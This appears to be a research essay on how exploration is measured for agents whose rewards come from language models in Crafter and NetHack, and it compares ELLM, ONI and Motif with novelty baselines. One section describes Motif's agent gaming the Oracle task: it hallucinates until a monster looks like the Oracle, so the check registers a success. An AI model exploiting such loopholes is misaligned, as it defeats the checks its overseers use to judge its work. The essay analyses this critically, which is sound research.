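| PPO (score 4.6%, reward 4.2) | Rainbow (score 4.3%, reward 5.0) |
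| RND without extrinsic reward (2.0%, 0.7) | Random play (1.6%, 2.1) |
| DLLM with GPT-4, 1 million steps (26.4%, 12.4) | Achievement Distillation, 1 million steps (21.8%, 12.6) |
| Human experts (50.5%, 14.3) | DLLM with GPT-4, 5 million steps (38.1%, 15.4) |

The gaps in reward are mostly no larger than the standard deviations, so the ranking by reward is uncertain. Still, a headline result can depend on the choice of measure. DLLM's reported 21.1% improvement in Crafter is the gap between the two Crafter scores in the third row, but DLLM had no lead in total reward.

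The second row matters most for ELLM because RND was one of its main baselines. RND does worse than random play on total reward but slightly better on Crafter score. Hafner argues that the Crafter score suits agents without extrinsic reward, which may do something a few times and then move on. RND's bonus encourages this because it fades over the whole of training. ELLM's list of completed goals resets every episode, so the agent can earn a reward for chopping a tree once in every new game. Counting achievements per episode gives full credit for that consistency. But the Novelty control's rewards also reset every episode, and it unlocked fewer than 3 achievements, so consistency can't explain the whole gap.

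Du and colleagues report neither Crafter scores nor a success rate for each achievement. A mean of 6 achievements could give a score anywhere from 2.5%, if the agent unlocked the same 6 every time, to 27.3%, if it unlocked all 22 equally often. The true score is probably near the bottom of this range, because the language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, and 11 of the 22 achievements depend on one. An agent that averaged 6 achievements without ever making a pickaxe couldn't score above about 6.5%.

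A novelty agent that unlocked each of 12 achievements in 10% of episodes would have a mean of 1.2, a fifth of ELLM's, but a score of 2.7%, slightly above the lowest score that ELLM could have. There is no evidence that RND did this in the ELLM experiments, and its score of 2.0% in Hafner's runs suggests that it doesn't explore very broadly, but the published figures can't rule it out. Reporting success rates and the score instead of the reward, as instructed on Crafter's page on PyPI, the main repository of Python software, would have settled the question.

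### Achievements and the words in ELLM's prompt

Every Crafter achievement is an event that can be described in a short phrase, and ELLM's prompt gave the language model the verbs for these phrases. Du and colleagues don't compare the prompt with the list of achievements, but the two are easy to match. The table's last column shows the seven example goals in the standard prompt.

| Verb in the prompt | Achievements it can describe | Example goals in the prompt |
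|---|---|---|
| Chop | Collect wood, collect a sapling | Chop tree, chop grass |
| Drink | Collect a drink | Drink water |
| Eat | Eat a cow, eat a plant | Eat plant |
| Attack | Defeat a zombie, defeat a skeleton | Attack skeleton, attack cow |
| Place | Place a table, a furnace, a plant, a stone | Place plant |
| Mine | Collect stone, coal, iron, a diamond | None |
| Make | Make a pickaxe or a sword from wood, stone or iron | None |
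| Sleep | Wake up | None |

The eight verbs cover all 22 achievements. The seven examples in the prompt each hint at a different achievement, provided that attacking a cow counts towards eating one, as it does in the original game. That is about a third of the achievements, slightly more than the 6 that ELLM unlocked in an average episode.

Du and colleagues counted ten sensible goals that earned a reward, six of which came from these examples. The language model therefore contributed only four sensible goals of its own, along with 11 poor ones.

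The best answer to this objection is their test of a prompt with only two example goals, "eat plant" and "attack skeleton", which left exploration about as good as before. Neither is an easy early goal, because a sapling takes hundreds of steps to become edible and skeletons live in caves. The agent must therefore have earned most of its achievements through goals that the model suggested without an example. The revised prompt still listed the eight verbs and described the game as similar to Minecraft, so the test shows that the examples weren't essential, but not that the model could have found the milestones without a list of the kinds of action that count.

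The reward and the measure also both give credit for a named event the first time it happens in an episode and nothing for repeats. Agents trained with RND or APT unlock achievements only as a side effect. This match between reward and measure is an advantage for ELLM, but the Novelty control had it too and still did badly, so an agent apparently needs to be rewarded for the right named events and not just for any named event.

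The count also misses some sophisticated behaviour. Hafner saw agents trained on Crafter's reward build tunnel systems, bridges, houses and plantations. An agent that builds a stone shelter gets credit for placing the first stone but not for the shelter, although the shelter may keep it alive long enough to unlock something else. Agents also get no direct credit for crossing the 64-by-64 map or remembering the way back to a lake.

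### The seven later tasks

Du and colleagues wanted agents to learn behaviour that people would find meaningful and that is likely to be useful later. They never claimed that ELLM maximises coverage. A list of meaningful milestones is a reasonable measure for their purpose. The claim about usefulness needs a separate test, which they provided by training agents on seven new tasks after the exploration phase.

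The table lists what each task required and compares it with the prompt's example goals. This comparison isn't in their paper either.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Steps that were examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Place crafting table | Chop a tree, place a table | Chop tree |
| Attack cow | Chase and attack a cow | All |
| Make wood sword | Chop a tree, place a table, chop another tree, make the sword | Chop tree |
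| Mine stone | Chop a tree, place a table, chop another tree, make a wood pickaxe, find and mine stone | Chop tree |
| Deforestation | Chop four trees in a row | All |
| Gardening | Collect water, then chop grass | All |
| Plant row | Plant two plants in a row | All |

Continuing to train the pretrained agents worked badly for every method. Du and colleagues instead trained a new agent from scratch on each task and let the pretrained one guide its exploration. Whenever the new agent was about to take a random action, it had a 50% chance of taking an action chosen by the pretrained agent instead. A pretrained agent that often chops trees and places tables would therefore lead the new one to the reward sooner.

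ELLM was the only method with a success rate above zero on all seven tasks. The version that performed best on average received the current goals as an input, and for these tests that input was the correct sequence of subgoals for each task. RND and APT had no comparable help. The version of ELLM that didn't see any goals is a fairer comparison, and it also had some success on every task. ELLM's exploration was therefore useful beyond the achievement count.

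The size of the benefit is hard to judge because results varied widely between tasks and between the five seeds. Each run depended on which skills the pretrained agent had learned. Most ELLM agents had learned to place tables and attack cows, so their results on those tasks were consistent. Few had learned to make a wood sword, so success on that task depended on how soon each new agent first made one by chance.

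The language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which is a necessary step in mining stone, so ELLM agents had no reason to practise it. Every pretraining method failed when only the final step was rewarded, so Du and colleagues added a reward for each subtask. The result on this task therefore depends partly on hints from the experimenters. A novelty bonus wouldn't have directed the agent to make a pickaxe either, but it would have rewarded the unfamiliar result if the agent had made one by chance.

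ELLM's captions couldn't describe a row, but it still had some success on the plant-row task, so its benefits aren't strictly limited to what the captions can express. But the task requires little that the captions can't express. The agent has to chop grass to get saplings and then place them, and the prompt included both actions as examples. Du and colleagues tested the two-example prompt only during pretraining, so it is unclear whether ELLM would have done as well on the seven tasks without the other five examples.

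These tasks support the claim that the language-model reward is useful for goals built from familiar actions. None of them required the agent to find a distant place, return to an earlier one or map an area, and a reward for coverage might have helped more with tasks of that kind.

### Unique locations in NetHack

Zheng and colleagues used a broader set of measures for agents trained without extrinsic reward: experience level, dungeon level, gold collected and "scout", the number of unique locations the agent explored. The first three closely match the prompt's advice to kill monsters, collect gold and go down the stairs. Only scout rewards exploring new locations regardless of what the agent finds there.

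All three versions of ONI made meaningful progress on all four measures. But the experiment included no novelty bonuses, so it can't show whether a language-model reward leads to more or less coverage than RND, E3B or NovelD. That comparison would have been useful because it is most likely to favour the baselines.

Scout isn't a neutral measure either, because a bonus for new positions rewards an agent for almost exactly what scout counts, just as ELLM rewards what the achievement count measures. Scout also rises when an agent goes deeper, since each dungeon level has new squares to visit. A high scout score with low experience and gold would be evidence that an agent travelled widely, but not that it played well.

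### Passing the Oracle test without finding the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues describe in detail the trick that let Motif's agent complete the Oracle task near the start of the game:

1. The agent survives, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It kills the monster and eats the corpse.
2. The agent starts to hallucinate, which makes nearby monsters look like characters from other parts of the game.
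3. The agent approaches a monster and doesn't attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent lives long enough, the monster may take on the appearance of the Oracle. The environment only checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it registers a success.

An agent trained only on the extrinsic reward never found this trick. In what Klissarov and colleagues call "misalignment by composition", the agent learned survival skills from the intrinsic reward, then used them to exploit a loophole for the extrinsic reward. The success rate of about 30% is therefore good evidence that Motif helps an agent learn a long and unlikely sequence of actions, but poor evidence that the agent explores the dungeon.

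The hallucination trick also complicates the idea that success measures favour named milestones. Motif's prompt didn't mention hallucination, yet the original, flawed Oracle test counted this unnamed strategy as a full success. That test can count success without the exploration it was meant to measure, and Crafter's achievement count can miss useful exploration.

In oracle-sober, the modified task that blocked the trick, the agent must stand by the Oracle while not hallucinating. Motif succeeded less often on this task. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that mentioning the Oracle in the prompt could help, since the character appears in only one of the dungeon's two downward branches. That would probably raise the success rate, but it would do so by adding human knowledge of where to look.

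With the reworded prompt, the agent looked for the real Oracle even though the loophole was still open. A success rate alone can't distinguish this agent from one that hallucinates on the first level, so papers on this task should also report how deep the successful agents went.

The exploit also affects the comparison between ONI and Motif. Zheng and colleagues knew about it but kept the original task for completeness. It was the only main task on which ONI's classification version fell short of Motif. They don't appear to report how their agents completed it, so ONI may have had a lower success rate because it found the real Oracle less often or only because it used the exploit less often. The third- and fourth-level tasks are more reliable because the agent has to actually enter the level.

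### Entropy and empowerment

Some researchers measure exploration without a list of milestones. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) is the closest recent example, because it uses Crafter. The study collected play from adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents, and compared their progress with entropy, information gain and empowerment.

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over different states. If $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, the entropy is

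$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

An agent that divides its time equally among eight areas has an entropy of 3 bits. One that spends 93% of its time in one area and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.56 bits, although it has visited all eight.

Information gain is how much an agent learns about its environment from what it observes. Empowerment is how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next. If an agent can move in four directions and each move leads to a different square, it has 2 bits of empowerment over the next step. If stone blocks it on all sides, moving gives it none, but a pickaxe would restore some. Empowerment is therefore one way to explain why tools are worth having without relying on their names.

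The study found that human performance consistently rose with entropy and empowerment. It also suggests that unfamiliar states may be a better guide early in exploration, while control may be a better guide later. These are correlations, so they don't show that an agent trained to maximise either quantity would explore as people do. But they suggest that a list of achievements measures only part of good exploration.

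Replacing achievements with the entropy of the agent's states would create a new bias, favouring APT over ELLM, because Du and colleagues describe APT as maximising that entropy. Empowerment would be a fairer measure, because none of ELLM, RND or APT trains on it directly, but it is harder to calculate, especially over many steps.

No published study appears to use entropy or empowerment to compare ELLM, Motif or ONI with novelty bonuses. Recent Crafter research still relies on achievements. *CrafterDojo*, for instance, uses the Crafter score and the total reward. A simple measure of coverage would be easy to add, since the game already provides the agent's coordinates for analysis, though the agent isn't allowed to see them.
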